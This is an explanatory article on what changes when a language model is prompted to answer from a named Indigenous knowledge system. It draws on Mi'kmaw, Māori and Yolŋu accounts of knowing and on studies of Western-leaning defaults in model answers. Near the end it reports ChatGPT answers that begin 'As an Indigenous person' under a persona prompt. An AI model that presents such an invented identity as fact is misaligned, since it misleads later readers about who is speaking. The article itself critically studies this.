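# Asking a language model to answer from an Indigenous knowledge system: what changes and what does not

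## What a prompt asks for when it names an Indigenous knowledge system

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes text in reply to a written instruction called a prompt. When the prompt names no perspective, the reply is the model's default answer. Some users instead ask the model to answer "from an Indigenous perspective" or from a named people's way of knowing. Such an instruction is an explicit framing, and it comes in two forms. A persona prompt tells the model to speak as a member of the people. A framework prompt asks it to reason with the people's concepts without claiming to be a member. Either form usually changes the style of the reply, but it may not change the reasoning or the conclusion. To judge whether it does, a reader needs some idea of what the user asked for.

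*Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024) uses "Indigenous" for peoples whose societies predate the arrival of European colonisers, who keep lasting ties to their territories, and who have their own languages, cultures and institutions. A knowledge system is the body of knowledge such a people holds, together with its rules about what counts as evidence, who may speak and what knowledge is for. An Indigenous epistemology is one people's account of knowing, and there are many. A chatbot has more difficulty with the rules than with the facts, because it can easily put a fact about a plant or a river into an English paragraph but tends to leave out the rules for stating or testing that fact.

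### Three peoples' accounts of knowing

The Mi'kmaq live in what is now eastern Canada and the north-eastern United States. In 2004 the Mi'kmaw Elder Albert Marshall put forward a principle he called two-eyed seeing, which means learning to see from one eye with the strengths of Indigenous knowledge and from the other with the strengths of Western knowledge, and using both eyes together for the benefit of all. He developed it with the Elder Murdena Marshall and the biologist Cheryl Bartlett during a long effort to teach Indigenous and Western science side by side at Cape Breton University. *Two-Eyed Seeing and other lessons learned within a co-learning journey* (Bartlett, Marshall and Marshall, 2012) treats any knowledge system as having four parts: an ontology (what exists), an epistemology (how people come to know it), a methodology (how they go about finding out) and an axiology (what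 they value). People who follow two-eyed seeing move back and forth between the two systems, because one may have more to offer in one situation and less in the next. According to *Two-Eyed Seeing and the Language of Healing* (Iwama, Marshall and colleagues), the principle neither merges the systems nor pastes bits of Indigenous knowledge into the Western one.

Murdena Marshall explains Mi'kmaw knowledge with four circles drawn around a medicinal plant. The outermost circle is physical knowledge of the medicine, which scientists can readily share. The next two, moving inward, are personal connection to the medicine and respect for it. The innermost is the medicine's sacred nature. She holds that people can truly understand it only in the language of that place, and that nobody can translate it out of Mi'kmaw.

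Mātauranga Māori is the knowledge of the Māori, the Indigenous people of Aotearoa New Zealand. Daniel Hikuroa describes its main parts in a 2018 University of Auckland policy briefing. Whakapapa is a framework of genealogy that links everything in the universe by descent. The maramataka is a lunar calendar for fishing, gathering and planting. Māori built it from centuries of observation, and its teachers taught pupils to keep testing it because natural cycles change. Pūrākau are traditional narratives. One describes a taniwha, a being whose presence signals danger, that lives in the Waitepuru stream in the Bay of Plenty in the form of a lizard. Its tail flicks from side to side where the stream runs out onto the plain. Hikuroa explains that after large floods the channel in the headwaters stayed in place, while the channel on the low ground often changed course. The narrative therefore describes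 how the stream behaves and warns people about it.

Hikuroa argues that much of this knowledge comes from methods consistent with science. For him, the critical difference is that mātauranga includes values and explains things according to a Māori worldview. He warns against using the tools of one system to analyse the foundations of the other. A reader who keeps the moving channel but discards the taniwha has taken only the outer circle, in Murdena Marshall's terms.

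The Yolŋu of northeast Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, set a stricter condition on knowing. Their verb *marŋgi* means at once to know, to be able to and to have rights in, according to a chapter by the Warlpiri leader Wanta Jampijinpa Pawu and others in Langton, Corn and Curkpatrick's *Indigenous Knowledge* (2024). Knowing about a thing in the abstract does not qualify. In *The 1998 Wentworth Lecture* (1999), the Yolŋu educator Raymattja Marika recalls learning through hunting trips, her grandmother's stories, songs and ceremonies, and says that Yolŋu have to show what they have learned in public, before a critical audience. *Yolŋu Metaphors for Learning*, which she wrote with Michael Christie under the surname Marika-Munuŋgiritj, contrasts the English talk of discovering and finding out, as if knowledge were hidden under something, with *galtha*, a spot where people from different groups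 sit on the ground together, negotiate and settle on a plan. On that account, people make knowledge by reaching agreement in a particular place. The aim of a Yolŋu education is to love and understand the homeland and the ancestors who provided it.

These accounts have much in common, but they differ on the purpose of knowledge and on ties to place and kin. A prompt that treats them as interchangeable will produce wrong answers about both. Albert Marshall speaks of using every available understanding to leave the world better for the young. Hikuroa's calendar is for getting the timing of food right. The Yolŋu elders who advised Marika's school wanted children to become confident Yolŋu in the modern world. Whakapapa connects all things by descent, whereas a Yolŋu person inherits a particular tract of land and a particular language from the father's side, and marries someone with a different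 tract and language.

Mi'kmaw and Yolŋu accounts differ most on who may share knowledge. Bartlett and colleagues report that Mi'kmaw Elders have a duty to pass their knowledge on, and that Murdena Marshall does not worry much about intellectual property because the core will not translate anyway. Albert Marshall worries that some people will be tempted to "just make it up", and wants recognised Elders and knowledge holders to check what anyone puts forward. The Yolŋu are concerned first with whether a person is entitled to share the knowledge. Christie gives the rule in *Computer Databases and Aboriginal Knowledge*: "You can only tell your own story". At a 2026 summit, Professor Marika-Yunupiŋu compared handling knowledge and power to preparing cycad palm fruit, which feeds people but poisons them if the cook skips the proper steps (National Indigenous Times, *Yolŋu leader brings lessons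 of power and process to AIATSIS Summit*, 2026). A chatbot's answer could therefore be accurate and still break a Yolŋu rule because of who is telling it.

### Why there is no pan-Indigenous method

Hilding Neilson, a Mi'kmaw astronomer, writes in *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* (2026) that there can be Mi'kmaw knowledges and Salish knowledges but no pan-Indigenous ones, and he repeats the warning in *Decolonizing technosignatures* (2026). He still works from a short list of premises that he finds among many peoples: knowledge depends on the knower and brings responsibility with it, it does not divide into disciplines, nature is sacred and is family, and what is above reflects what is below.

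The list is useful, but his own example shows how little can be learned from it alone. The Mi'kmaq connect the premise about above and below with the story of a constellation, Muin the Bear, and seven bird hunters. That story is tied to the animals and seasons of Mi'kmaw country, and nobody could work it out from the premise. Someone who prompts a model for "an Indigenous perspective" is, at best, asking for the list.

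Naming a people narrows the request but does not fully specify it. Graham (2008), in *Some Thoughts about the Philosophical Underpinnings of Aboriginal Worldviews*, writes about Aboriginal Australians in general and offers two precepts, that the land is the law and that you are not alone in the world. She also says that every clan has its own Dreaming, its own explanation of existence. Marika describes two images that guided the school at Yirrkala. *Ganma*, a lagoon where salt water meets fresh, belongs to the Yirritja half of Yolŋu society and stands for Yolŋu and European knowledge working together with each kept whole. *Milngurr*, a sacred spring whose ebb and flow stands for the way people learn, belongs to the Dhuwa half. Albert Marshall says that no one person ever holds more than a small piece of the knowledge.

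### What the prompt does inside the model

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. A user's prompt does not change these numbers. The model uses them to compute how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Including "from a Mi'kmaw perspective" in the prompt changes these likelihoods in favour of whatever tended to accompany such words in the training text, whether that text came from Mi'kmaw scholars, anthropologists or tourist brochures.

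Naming a people therefore adds no knowledge of that people. *Federated Customization of Large Models* (2026), which compares ways of adapting a model, says that a prompt guides the output without any training and that the model's own capability limits the result. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence, though it varied the language of the question instead of naming a perspective. It scored eight models on their knowledge of the culture of the Igbo, a people of Nigeria, separately from the quality of their language. For six of them, asking in Igbo instead of English made no significant difference to the knowledge scores, and the gaps were already there in English. One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did markedly better in Igbo, so a change of wording can evidently draw out knowledge that another wording leaves unused.

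A prompt adds knowledge only when the user pastes in an Elder's published account or tells the model to rely only on certain documents. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) calls this knowledge injection and contrasts it with treating the model as an authority that will give the truth if the question is clear enough. Knowledge injection lets readers inspect the evidence behind the answer.

Even then, the prompt contains only text. Christie regards a stored document as information left over from an earlier act of knowing, which produces knowledge again only when people use it together. Whether current AI can carry Indigenous knowledge at all is disputed, and Lewis and colleagues want to rebuild the technology on Indigenous foundations. What a framing changes in an answer is a narrower question that can be studied without settling that dispute.

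### Five things a framing may change

The following example is constructed, and no model produced the answers. Suppose someone asks, "Is it safe to build a house on the flat land beside the Waitepuru stream?" and the default answer is to consult the official flood map, hire an engineer, and build if the site lies outside the flood zone. The user then adds, "Answer from mātauranga Māori." The new answer could differ from the default in any of five respects.

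| What changes | What the constructed answer now contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Words and symbols | A Māori greeting, and *awa* for "stream". The advice is the same. |
| 2. Themes and stated values | A passage on the stream as kin and on duties to grandchildren. The advice is the same. |
| 3. What counts as evidence | The pūrākau of the flicking tail, as a record of where the channel has moved. The answer weighs it alongside the flood map. |
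| 4. The conclusion | Advice not to build on the flat, even where the map shows no flood zone. |
| 5. Traceable source and authority | A reference to Hikuroa's published account, and advice to ask the local *hapū* (communities) about the narrative. |

A surface change alters only the words of an answer. Replacing "stream" with *awa* is a translation, and the builder still does exactly what they would have done before. *DIWALI* (2025) found a similar pattern when it asked models to adapt texts for Indian readers. The models often replaced individual items with Indian ones but failed to connect events and scenarios in a way that made sense to those readers. This illustrates the pattern, but the evidence is indirect, and the models analysed closely were small and well behind those now in use.

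A change in the evidence or in the conclusion is a substantive change, and either can happen without the other. If the flood map also shows the whole flat under water, the pūrākau does not change the conclusion but gives the builder a second, independent reason for it. A conclusion that changes without new evidence is more worrying. For example, a model might advise against building merely because of the stereotype that Indigenous peoples respect nature.

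Neilson's own work shows a person making both changes in the open. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, *N*, by multiplying seven quantities:

*N* = *R*\* × *f*P × *n*e × *f*L × *f*I × *f*C × *L*

The factors in the Drake equation are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of planets in each system, the fractions that develop life, intelligence and civilisation, and the time *L* for which a civilisation stays detectable. Neilson keeps the first three. He sets the fraction for intelligence to 1, reasoning that if nature is family, humans are not its only intelligent members. He raises the fraction for civilisation because Indigenous nations are civilisations whether or not they build radios. The usual reasoning puts *L* at about a century, but he points to at least 60,000 years of Indigenous civilisation in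 Australia and more than 15,000 in North America. Since *N*, the estimated number of detectable civilisations, is proportional to *L*, that substitution alone multiplies the estimate by between 150 and 600, making civilisations abundant rather than rare.

A critic can object that the two totals count different things, because the second *L* measures how long civilisations exist, not how long anyone could detect them. Neilson agrees, and says that the results do not conflict. His premises have changed both the question and the answer. Graham goes further, contrasting the Western question "What's the meaning of life?" with an Aboriginal one, "What is it that wants to know?" Someone who checks only for a different verdict could mistake a reply like that for a failure to answer.

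None of this guarantees that the answer's content comes from the people named in the prompt. A model could invent a taniwha for a stream that has none, treat it as evidence and advise against building. That answer would score on both evidence and conclusion, but it would be the fabrication Albert Marshall warns about. A grounded answer therefore also needs the fifth item, which is that a reader must be able to trace its content to sources or people the community recognises, so citing a book the community rejects would not be enough.

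The classification of the remaining features, themes and stated values, is open to argument. There is a good case that they are substance. Hikuroa lists the joining of facts and values among the features that distinguish mātauranga from science, and Bartlett and colleagues count values as one of the four parts of any knowledge system. For someone who reasons from whakapapa, the stream's place in the family may be among the first facts about it. But a model can easily produce a sentence about kinship that has no effect on the rest of its answer. *CURE* (2025) criticises "thin" tests of cultural understanding for this reason, since they often record only whether a model endorses a value. Its own "thick" test has the model make a decision in a given situation and explain its reasons in free text. In the example of the house by the stream, the passage on kinship is part of the reasoning if it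 leads the answer to count harm to the stream as a reason not to build, but it is decoration if the builder could delete it and follow the same advice for the same reasons.

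## Record what the model says when no perspective is named

The first step is to ask the question plainly and keep the reply, because you need to know what the model would have answered without a framing to tell what the framing changed. For the house by the Waitepuru stream, the plain question is whether it is safe to build there, with no mention of Māori knowledge, the user's background or the answer the user hopes for.

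One default answer is not enough, because a model picks among likely words and can answer the same question differently each time. If three in ten default answers already advise asking the local *hapū*, a user who records only one has a 70 per cent chance of missing that advice, and may then attribute it to the framing if it appears in the framed answer. With five default answers the chance falls to 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, and with ten to about 3 per cent.

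Each try should start in a new conversation so that earlier replies cannot influence it. The user should switch off any feature that carries saved details between conversations, and note the model's name, the date and the language. The date matters because companies keep changing the model behind a chat window. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list five changes to the version or style of ChatGPT's everyday model between January and May 2026. On 11 March the company also removed GPT-5.1, so ChatGPT users could no longer repeat a baseline taken from that model in February.

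The default advice about the house, to consult a flood map and an engineer, is sensible, but it reflects a particular perspective, one that accepts official maps and professional opinion as evidence and leaves out the pūrākau. A default answer can have three separate faults: it can favour one tradition, change with the language or the model, or leave its perspective unstated. A textbook of English law covers only one tradition, but it does so consistently and names that tradition in its title, so it misleads few readers.

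Four studies are relevant to these faults. One includes Māori among its groups, and another puts everything Indigenous in a single category. The other two compare countries, so their evidence is indirect.

### Which way default answers lean

Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2025), in *WorldView-Bench*, counted whose ideas turn up when a question leaves room for several. They put 175 open questions to eight models, for example whether it is ever justifiable to sacrifice individual rights for the greater good. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then picked out the cultural references in the replies and sorted them into eight groups: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, African, Latin American, Indigenous and other. If *p*ᵢ is the share of references that belongs to group *i*, the evenness of the spread is

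*S* = −(Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log 8

The score is 0 when every reference belongs to one group and 1 when all eight groups have equal shares. With a plain instruction to answer accurately, the eight models averaged 0.13. If only two groups appeared, a score of 0.13 would mean that about 92% of references belonged to one group and 8% to the second. Western references dominated, apart from the "other" group, which also included references to no culture. Fanar, a model built in Qatar for Arabic speakers, had almost the same spread as the rest, with slightly more Islamic references.

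Mushtaq and colleagues then changed the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator of a chat service places before the user's message. The new prompt instructed the model to reason as a critical social scientist who draws on many traditions. The average score doubled to 0.26, and one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 0.56. The score rose to 0.94 in a further set-up, where separate copies of GPT-4o each represented one culture and another copy merged their replies. This last score shows little more than that the copies followed instructions, because the designers had assigned one to each culture and asked for a synthesis.

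The team reads too much into a score of 0.13 by describing it as 13 per cent inclusive. The formula gives a higher score to an even spread whether or not the question calls for one, and it counts references, so a passing mention of Confucius adds as much as an argument built on his teaching. Its Indigenous category flattens the differences between peoples, because it covers every continent with one description, of spiritual ties to nature and ancestral tradition. The models are also old; OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The direction of the lean holds despite these objections, and it agrees with what researchers have found by giving models value surveys.

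A model's default has practical consequences when people ask about health. In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) created 60 imaginary patients, ten from each of six groups: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. They took each group's health-related values and norms from profiles that cultural experts had compiled through interviews. A norm might be deferring to elders or hesitating to question a doctor. The researchers randomly chose which values each patient held, and used these to work out which norms the patient wanted to follow, which to avoid and which did not matter. They then generated 18 earlier conversations per patient that hinted at these wishes without naming the patient's background.

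Each patient asked 52 real questions from health forums, giving 3,120 patient-question pairs. A model scored on "follow" when its answer accommodated a norm the patient wanted, and on "avoid" when its answer respected the patient's wish to avoid a norm. The table compares default answers, which the model gave from the question alone, with answers it gave when it also had the earlier conversations.

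| Model | Follow, question alone | Follow, with hints | Avoid, question alone | Avoid, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1% | 4.9% | 38.2% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 38.2% | 46.0% |
| Llama 90B | 1.8% | 2.6% | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 1.4% | 6.2% | 28.6% | 43.7% |

The "question alone" columns show the baseline. A model given no information about the patient cannot be adapting to them, yet it satisfies between 29 and 47 per cent of the wishes to avoid a norm and almost none of the wishes to follow one, because its default answer already leaves these practices out. Varadarajan and colleagues call this a Western default. The hints raised the follow scores by a few points at most, and no model scored above 27 per cent even with an explicit list of the patient's norms.

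The Māori patients had the highest overall scores of the six groups on every health topic. The researchers suggest that distinctive Māori words and customs in the earlier conversations gave the models clearer signals. But part of the result may come from avoidance, on which the Māori patients scored notably well, because a model can do well on avoidance by leaving Māori practice out for everyone. Follow scores stayed between 0 and 7 per cent for nearly all groups.

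The scoring is also rough. GPT-5.2 wrote the checklists and marked the answers, including its own. On a sample of the marking, it agreed with one human annotator 64 per cent of the time and with the other 62 per cent, while the two humans agreed with each other 74 per cent of the time. No Māori patient took part. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but marking errors would have to strongly favour one side to produce a gap between 3 and 47 per cent.

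A model can also write from a particular standpoint by default, such as that of an insider or an outsider to a culture. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) asked five models to write interviews between a reporter and local people in one of ten countries. The prompt specified the country and the interviewee's name, age, gender and job, but not whether the reporter belonged there. A sixth model, checked against human judges, then classified whether the reporter came across as an insider or an outsider.

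The reporter was an outsider in 5 to 21 per cent of scripts for interviews set in the United States, depending on the model, and in 73 to 94 per cent of those set in Papua New Guinea. The distinctive words were "inclusion" and "individualism" in the American scripts, and "feathers", "headdresses", "tribes" and "ceremonial" in the Papua New Guinean ones. Reporters asked American interviewees about their own thinking, and asked people elsewhere about tradition and its conflict with modern life.

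The researchers first suspected that the models lacked facts, so they gave GPT-4o relevant passages from Wikipedia or Reddit, but that did not help. Instructions to avoid assumptions and ask open questions did narrow the gap, but GPT-4o then wrote more as an outsider everywhere. On a smaller set of prompts, the share of scripts in which its reporter was an outsider rose from 0 to 49 per cent for the American scripts and from 81 to 100 per cent for the Papua New Guinean ones.

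Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the task. An interviewer should take nothing for granted, and a confident insider's voice would be worse in some settings. Under the Yolŋu rule that people may tell only their own story, for example, a model has no standing to write as a Yolŋu person at all. Wan and colleagues define fairness as taking the same stance towards every culture, so the unfairness lies in treating American life as the ordinary case that needs no explaining. A baseline answer may show this in small word choices, such as saying that Māori *believe* a stream has a guardian but that engineers *know* how it floods.

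### How far the default shifts

A user might accept a model's default perspective if it were consistent. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested this with 60 short prompts on tax, labour protection, pensions, schooling and similar matters, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". The answers depend on the country, but the prompts do not name one. Seven models answered matching English and Chinese versions of each prompt under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who did not know which model had written each answer, recorded which country's or region's rules it relied on. A second annotator relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed on 83 per cent.

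Averaged over the seven models, the results for the first and third conditions were as follows.

| Language and instruction | US rules | Chinese rules | Another single place | Several places | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none added | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| Chinese, none added | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 36% |
| English, one answer only | 75% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
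| Chinese, one answer only | 2% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

A person who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese may live in Toronto. Yet in all seven models, four American and three Chinese, the language of the question went with a large shift, in the same direction, in whose rules the answer described. The study does not show that language alone caused the shift, because translation also changes wording and companies may add hidden instructions for different regions. Wang and Suresh also cannot tell whether the pattern comes from the training text, in which English legal terms often appear beside American institutions, or from the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

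The choice of model mattered too. Across all three conditions, GPT-5.4 relied on US rules in 25 per cent of its English answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in 54 per cent. In the interview study, the reporter in India was an outsider in 19 per cent of the scripts from Alibaba's model Qwen and in 51 per cent of those from GPT-4o. Small samples also add noise. For Meta's model Llama, the figure for India was 39 per cent over the full set of prompts and 62 per cent over a subset an eighth of the size. If a user switches models between the baseline and the framed answer, any difference may well come from the switch rather than the framing.

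The audit is limited for Indigenous questions because it recorded countries and regions, so an answer based on New Zealand statutes and one that also took account of Māori customary law would have had the same label. Many Indigenous people ask their questions in English, and the country whose rules models most often apply in English is the United States. The audit therefore suggests that someone asking about fishing rights in Aotearoa could get an answer based on US law, with no sign that any other law exists.

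### What the user cannot see

The annotators in the audit often had to work out the country from clues, such as a mention of the Internal Revenue Service or the State Council. A reader who knows American institutions will recognize the Internal Revenue Service immediately, but a newcomer to a country, who needs the advice more, may miss such clues. Wang and Suresh cite a Canadian business report from the 2026 tax season in which accountants described correcting AI advice that had applied US tax rules to their Canadian clients.

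When a model answers in general terms, it is harder to tell which perspective it is using. In the audit, about a quarter of the English answers without added instructions named no country and spoke of principles. When the models were told to give a single answer, that share fell to 8 per cent and the US share rose from 24 to 75 per cent. The models had no new information about the user, so the instruction alone was enough to draw out a particular country's rules. Wang and Suresh call this condition a commitment test. Anyone taking a baseline can run one after the plain runs by opening a new conversation and asking the same question with a request for one best answer. If ten balanced replies about the stream turn into "follow the council's flood map" when the model has to choose, the user has learned which kind of evidence it puts first.

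It also helps to list the features of each plain answer that the annotators relied on, which are institutions, laws, agencies, procedures and technical terms. The list should also include the sources used as evidence and the people recommended for the user to consult. A reader who has a vague feeling that an answer is Western can then check these specific features against the framed version.

The commitment test is limited because it shows what the model produces when pressed, which may not be what shaped the original reply, and because the wording of the instruction can alter the result. Hidden system prompts cause a similar problem. The *WorldView-Bench* experiment doubled the spread of cultural references with text that an ordinary user would never see. Two apps built on the same model could therefore have different defaults without their users knowing why.

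### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override, and says the defaults "will not work for all users and contexts". Two entries concern perspective. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists them as "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", and says users can change both. The model should therefore aim to be objective unless a user names a perspective, in which case it should generally answer from that perspective.

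The rules therefore provide for explicit framing, but their wording doesn't fit Indigenous knowledge well. A knowledge system is more than a position on a spectrum of opinion, and a model that follows both entries could treat the flood map as fact and the pūrākau as only a viewpoint. In August 2025, OpenAI used its own sentence about the opinion spectrum as an example of a rule that different models will interpret differently.

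OpenAI revised the document again on 18 August 2026, and lists among the changes a clarification of how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This guidance could matter a good deal for a question such as what the taniwha in the Waitepuru stream means for a building plan. A model might correct the premise that there is a taniwha in the stream, explain it from outside the knowledge system, or reason from it. Only the last of these answers the question as the user put it.

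Anthropic, which makes Claude, places more weight on judgement. In *Claude's new constitution*, which announces its governing document, the company says it wants its models to apply broad principles to new situations and keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviours. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most unsafe or unhelpful behaviour to harmful values, a lack of wisdom, or limited knowledge of the model itself, the world and the context of its use. On that reasoning, a model that applies the wrong country's law or overlooks whose land the question concerns has failed to understand the situation. The approach leaves room for a model to answer within a user's framework without a separate rule for each people. However, Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can make a model's behaviour easier to predict and test.

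Neither company's document can replace a baseline. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a public framework for model behaviour that is partly a target, not a claim that the models already behave that way. The audit tested GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model, and a quarter of its English answers still relied on US rules that nobody had asked for.

### Whether a model should have a default at all

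Varadarajan and colleagues observe that people seldom declare their heritage or beliefs when they ask for help, so a model usually has to answer without being given a perspective. It can either use a default or guess the user's perspective, and guesses go wrong in predictable ways. The shift from American to Chinese rules in the audit looks like such a guess, with the model inferring the user's location from their language. That inference fails immigrants and international students in particular.

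Guessing a person's culture is riskier than guessing their country. A model might infer from a Māori greeting that the user wants Māori health practices. In *CCBENCH*, the average Māori patient wanted to follow 4.7 of 19 norms, wanted to avoid 4.3 and did not mind about the other ten. The researchers assigned the underlying values at random, so these figures don't describe anyone's actual wishes, but they show how a model could identify someone's background correctly and still be wrong about half of what that person cares about. A plain answer at least leaves the person free to ask for more.

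The opposing argument is that the answer a model gives when no perspective is named isn't neutral. It suits people who already hold the assumptions behind it, and they get it without effort. Everyone else must first notice that something is missing, and the low follow scores suggest that something often is. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. When it asked more than a thousand people worldwide for their views on model behaviour in 2025, it wrote that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone and that "the defaults of a model are powerful".

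The objections to guessing are strong enough to justify having a default, but not leaving it unlabelled. Wang and Suresh propose that a model should ask for the location when a question depends on it, or state at the start which country's rules it is describing. They admit that constant questions would annoy people and that long comparisons are hard to read. The same approach could work for knowledge systems. The model might open its answer about the house by saying that the answer relies on the official flood map and engineering practice, and that local Māori accounts of the stream may add to these. Reading this would take the builder a few seconds and show them what to ask for next. Wang and Suresh leave it to studies with real users to find out whether people would notice such a sentence or act on it.

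## Asking the model to speak as an Indigenous person or to "Indigenise" an answer

After recording a set of default answers, a user can add a framing and compare the results. The quickest framings to type tell the model to rewrite its answer ("Indigenise response") or to speak as a member of a group ("you are a First Nations person"). Researchers have tried both on ChatGPT, though not often. *Indigenous Knowledges and Perspectives in the Age of GenAI* (2025), a systematic review, looked for peer-reviewed studies of generative AI and Indigenous communities in higher education and found none, so the reviewers relaxed their criteria and read seven journals and reports published elsewhere. The direct evidence comes from a handful of small studies in which people read a few answers closely.

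### One question and three rewrites

In *AI and Settler-colonial Cis-hetero Hegemony*, Bennett, Liddelow-Hunt and colleagues (2025) asked a GPT model one question, "What is life's purpose?" They kept the first answer as a baseline and had the model modify it under three instructions.

| Instruction | What the answer gave as life's purpose |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Personal joy, continuous growth, global impact, inspiring others, leaving a legacy |
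| "Indigenise response" | Community, ancestors, nature, connection, sharing knowledge |
| "Queer response" | Radical kindness, inclusivity, LGBTQ+ rights |
| "Indigenise and queer response" | A jumble of the other answers, loosely about cultural strength and queer liberation |

Of the five things a framing may change, Indigenising this answer changed the words, the themes and the conclusion. Someone who lived by the baseline answer would try to leave a mark on the world, while someone who lived by the Indigenised one would look to the people and places they came from. The conclusion changed easily because the question is what life is for, and the answer to that is what a person values, so new themes bring a new conclusion. In the example of the house by the stream, a model could add the same themes without changing the building advice.

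The rewrite fails on the fifth item, a traceable source. "Indigenise response" doesn't specify a particular people, so readers can't tell whose ancestors the answer refers to or which community would recognise its account of them. The rewrite also kept the original question, which Graham's Aboriginal counter-question, "What is it that wants to know?", would have replaced.

Bennett and colleagues compared the answers using critical discourse analysis, a way of reading texts for their assumptions about power. They read as Indigenous, queer and Indigenous-queer authors. They were most struck that the Indigenised answer placed Indigenous life outside settler colonialism, in which newcomers stay on a people's land and govern it. The answer therefore left out sovereignty and self-determination, which are both priorities of the movement for Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples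 to govern the collection, use and interpretation of data about them.

An Indigenous account of life's purpose need not mention colonisation, and Graham's two precepts, about the land and about not being alone, do not. Its absence from the Indigenised answer may therefore not be a fault. This defends the answer only partly, because the model wrote readily about rights when told to queer its answer, yet included no politics when told to Indigenise it. Bennett and colleagues also fault the queer answer for leaving queer people no way to exist outside politics. They object that the model gave each group a fixed role. The four answers show that this happened once but are too few to show how often it happens.

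They are more hopeful about the combined instruction. Its answer was incoherent but included both political and apolitical elements, and they suggest that asking for several identities may disrupt the system's control of the story. But if the earlier answers were still in the conversation, we would expect the model to blend them anyway. Giving each instruction in a new conversation would help to distinguish between these explanations.

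The themes themselves are also open to doubt. *Insidious by Design* (2026) examines African characters written by language models, which define these characters mainly by sacrifice for the family and duty to the community. The paper argues that this does not represent Ubuntu, the African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through other people, because the models take an individualist view in which the individual comes first and then gives something up. The same could be true of "community" in the Indigenised answer, though the evidence is indirect because it concerns African characters. A list of themes cannot show whether it is, since the word would appear either way. A reader would have to check whether the answer treats relations as what makes a person, or only advises a person to be generous to others.

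### Personas of Australian First Nations people

In *Generative AI and Australian First Nations Representation*, McMaster, Morrison and colleagues (2026) told generative AI tools to adopt the persona of an Australian First Nations person, an instruction they call problematic. Four researchers then examined the results through collaborative autoethnography, in which each person reflects on their own experience of the material and the group analyses those reflections.

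The researchers found the outputs often superficial, generalised and culturally insensitive. Their First Nations content analysis found that the outputs tended to describe Australia's many peoples as if they were one and to reinforce stereotypes. The outputs also often drew on Western narratives instead of First Nations worldviews. In their reflections, the researchers raised concerns about misinformation and cultural inaccuracy, which are different faults from the omission that Bennett and colleagues describe.

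Some of the flattening comes from the prompt. "An Australian First Nations person" doesn't specify a clan or country, even though each clan has its own Dreaming. A real person who fitted that description would come from a particular place and would probably name it.

An earlier conference paper by the same team, *First Nation academics' perspectives on misappropriating generative AI outputs* (Morrison, McMaster and colleagues, 2024), identifies the model as ChatGPT 4.0 and describes interviews with seven First Nations academics. The team had found no other study of texts produced by telling a model to be a First Nations person. The interviews brought in readers from outside the team, but the findings were preliminary, and the later article rests on the four researchers' own reflections.

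A classroom exercise from 2023 shows that a user may have to work against a model's default responses even without asking for a persona. In *Critical AI and Indigenous Storytelling*, Tekobbe started with a prompt that a Facebook user had given ChatGPT-4 in March of that year. The prompt asked for a story about a young Choctaw boy on the Trail of Tears, the forced removal of the Choctaw and other nations from the south-eastern United States in the 1830s, and all the hardships he would have faced. In November, Tekobbe ran the prompt again, then changed the boy to a girl, then added "without a happy ending".

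She read from the four stories to a class of nine students. They called the story "sanitized", though they noticed more nuance in the later versions. They were disturbed that the model had written fiction and left out lived experience, and one asked what the point was of having AI make up a story. They also worried that it did not encourage anyone to do research or check facts.

The original prompt had already asked for hardship, but Tekobbe still added a phrase to rule out a happy ending. The phrase corrects the plot without giving the model a Choctaw account to work from. The students had only a basic knowledge of the Trail of Tears, and one said she knew more about the Oregon Trail, so they could judge the stories' tone better than their accuracy. The first story also came more than seven months before the others, so some of the nuance may be due to a change in the model or to chance.

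### A speaker who does not exist

A persona prompt can lead a model to begin its answer with a false statement about itself. *Definition of Indigenous peoples*, posted by a health-policy project at McMaster University in Canada, shows three ChatGPT answers to a request to act as an Indigenous person and define Indigenous peoples. Two of the answers begin "As an Indigenous person". The third describes Indigenous peoples without claiming to be Indigenous.

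The user asked for the pretence, so nobody in that conversation was deceived, but later readers could be. The project next had ChatGPT merge the three answers into an impersonal definition, which keeps much of what the invented speaker said but drops the "I". Someone who read that definition in a policy paper would have no way of knowing where it came from. As a safeguard, a group of Indigenous people from Bolivia is taking part in the project to make sure that the work includes Indigenous values, according to McMaster University's *ChatGPT in health policy*.

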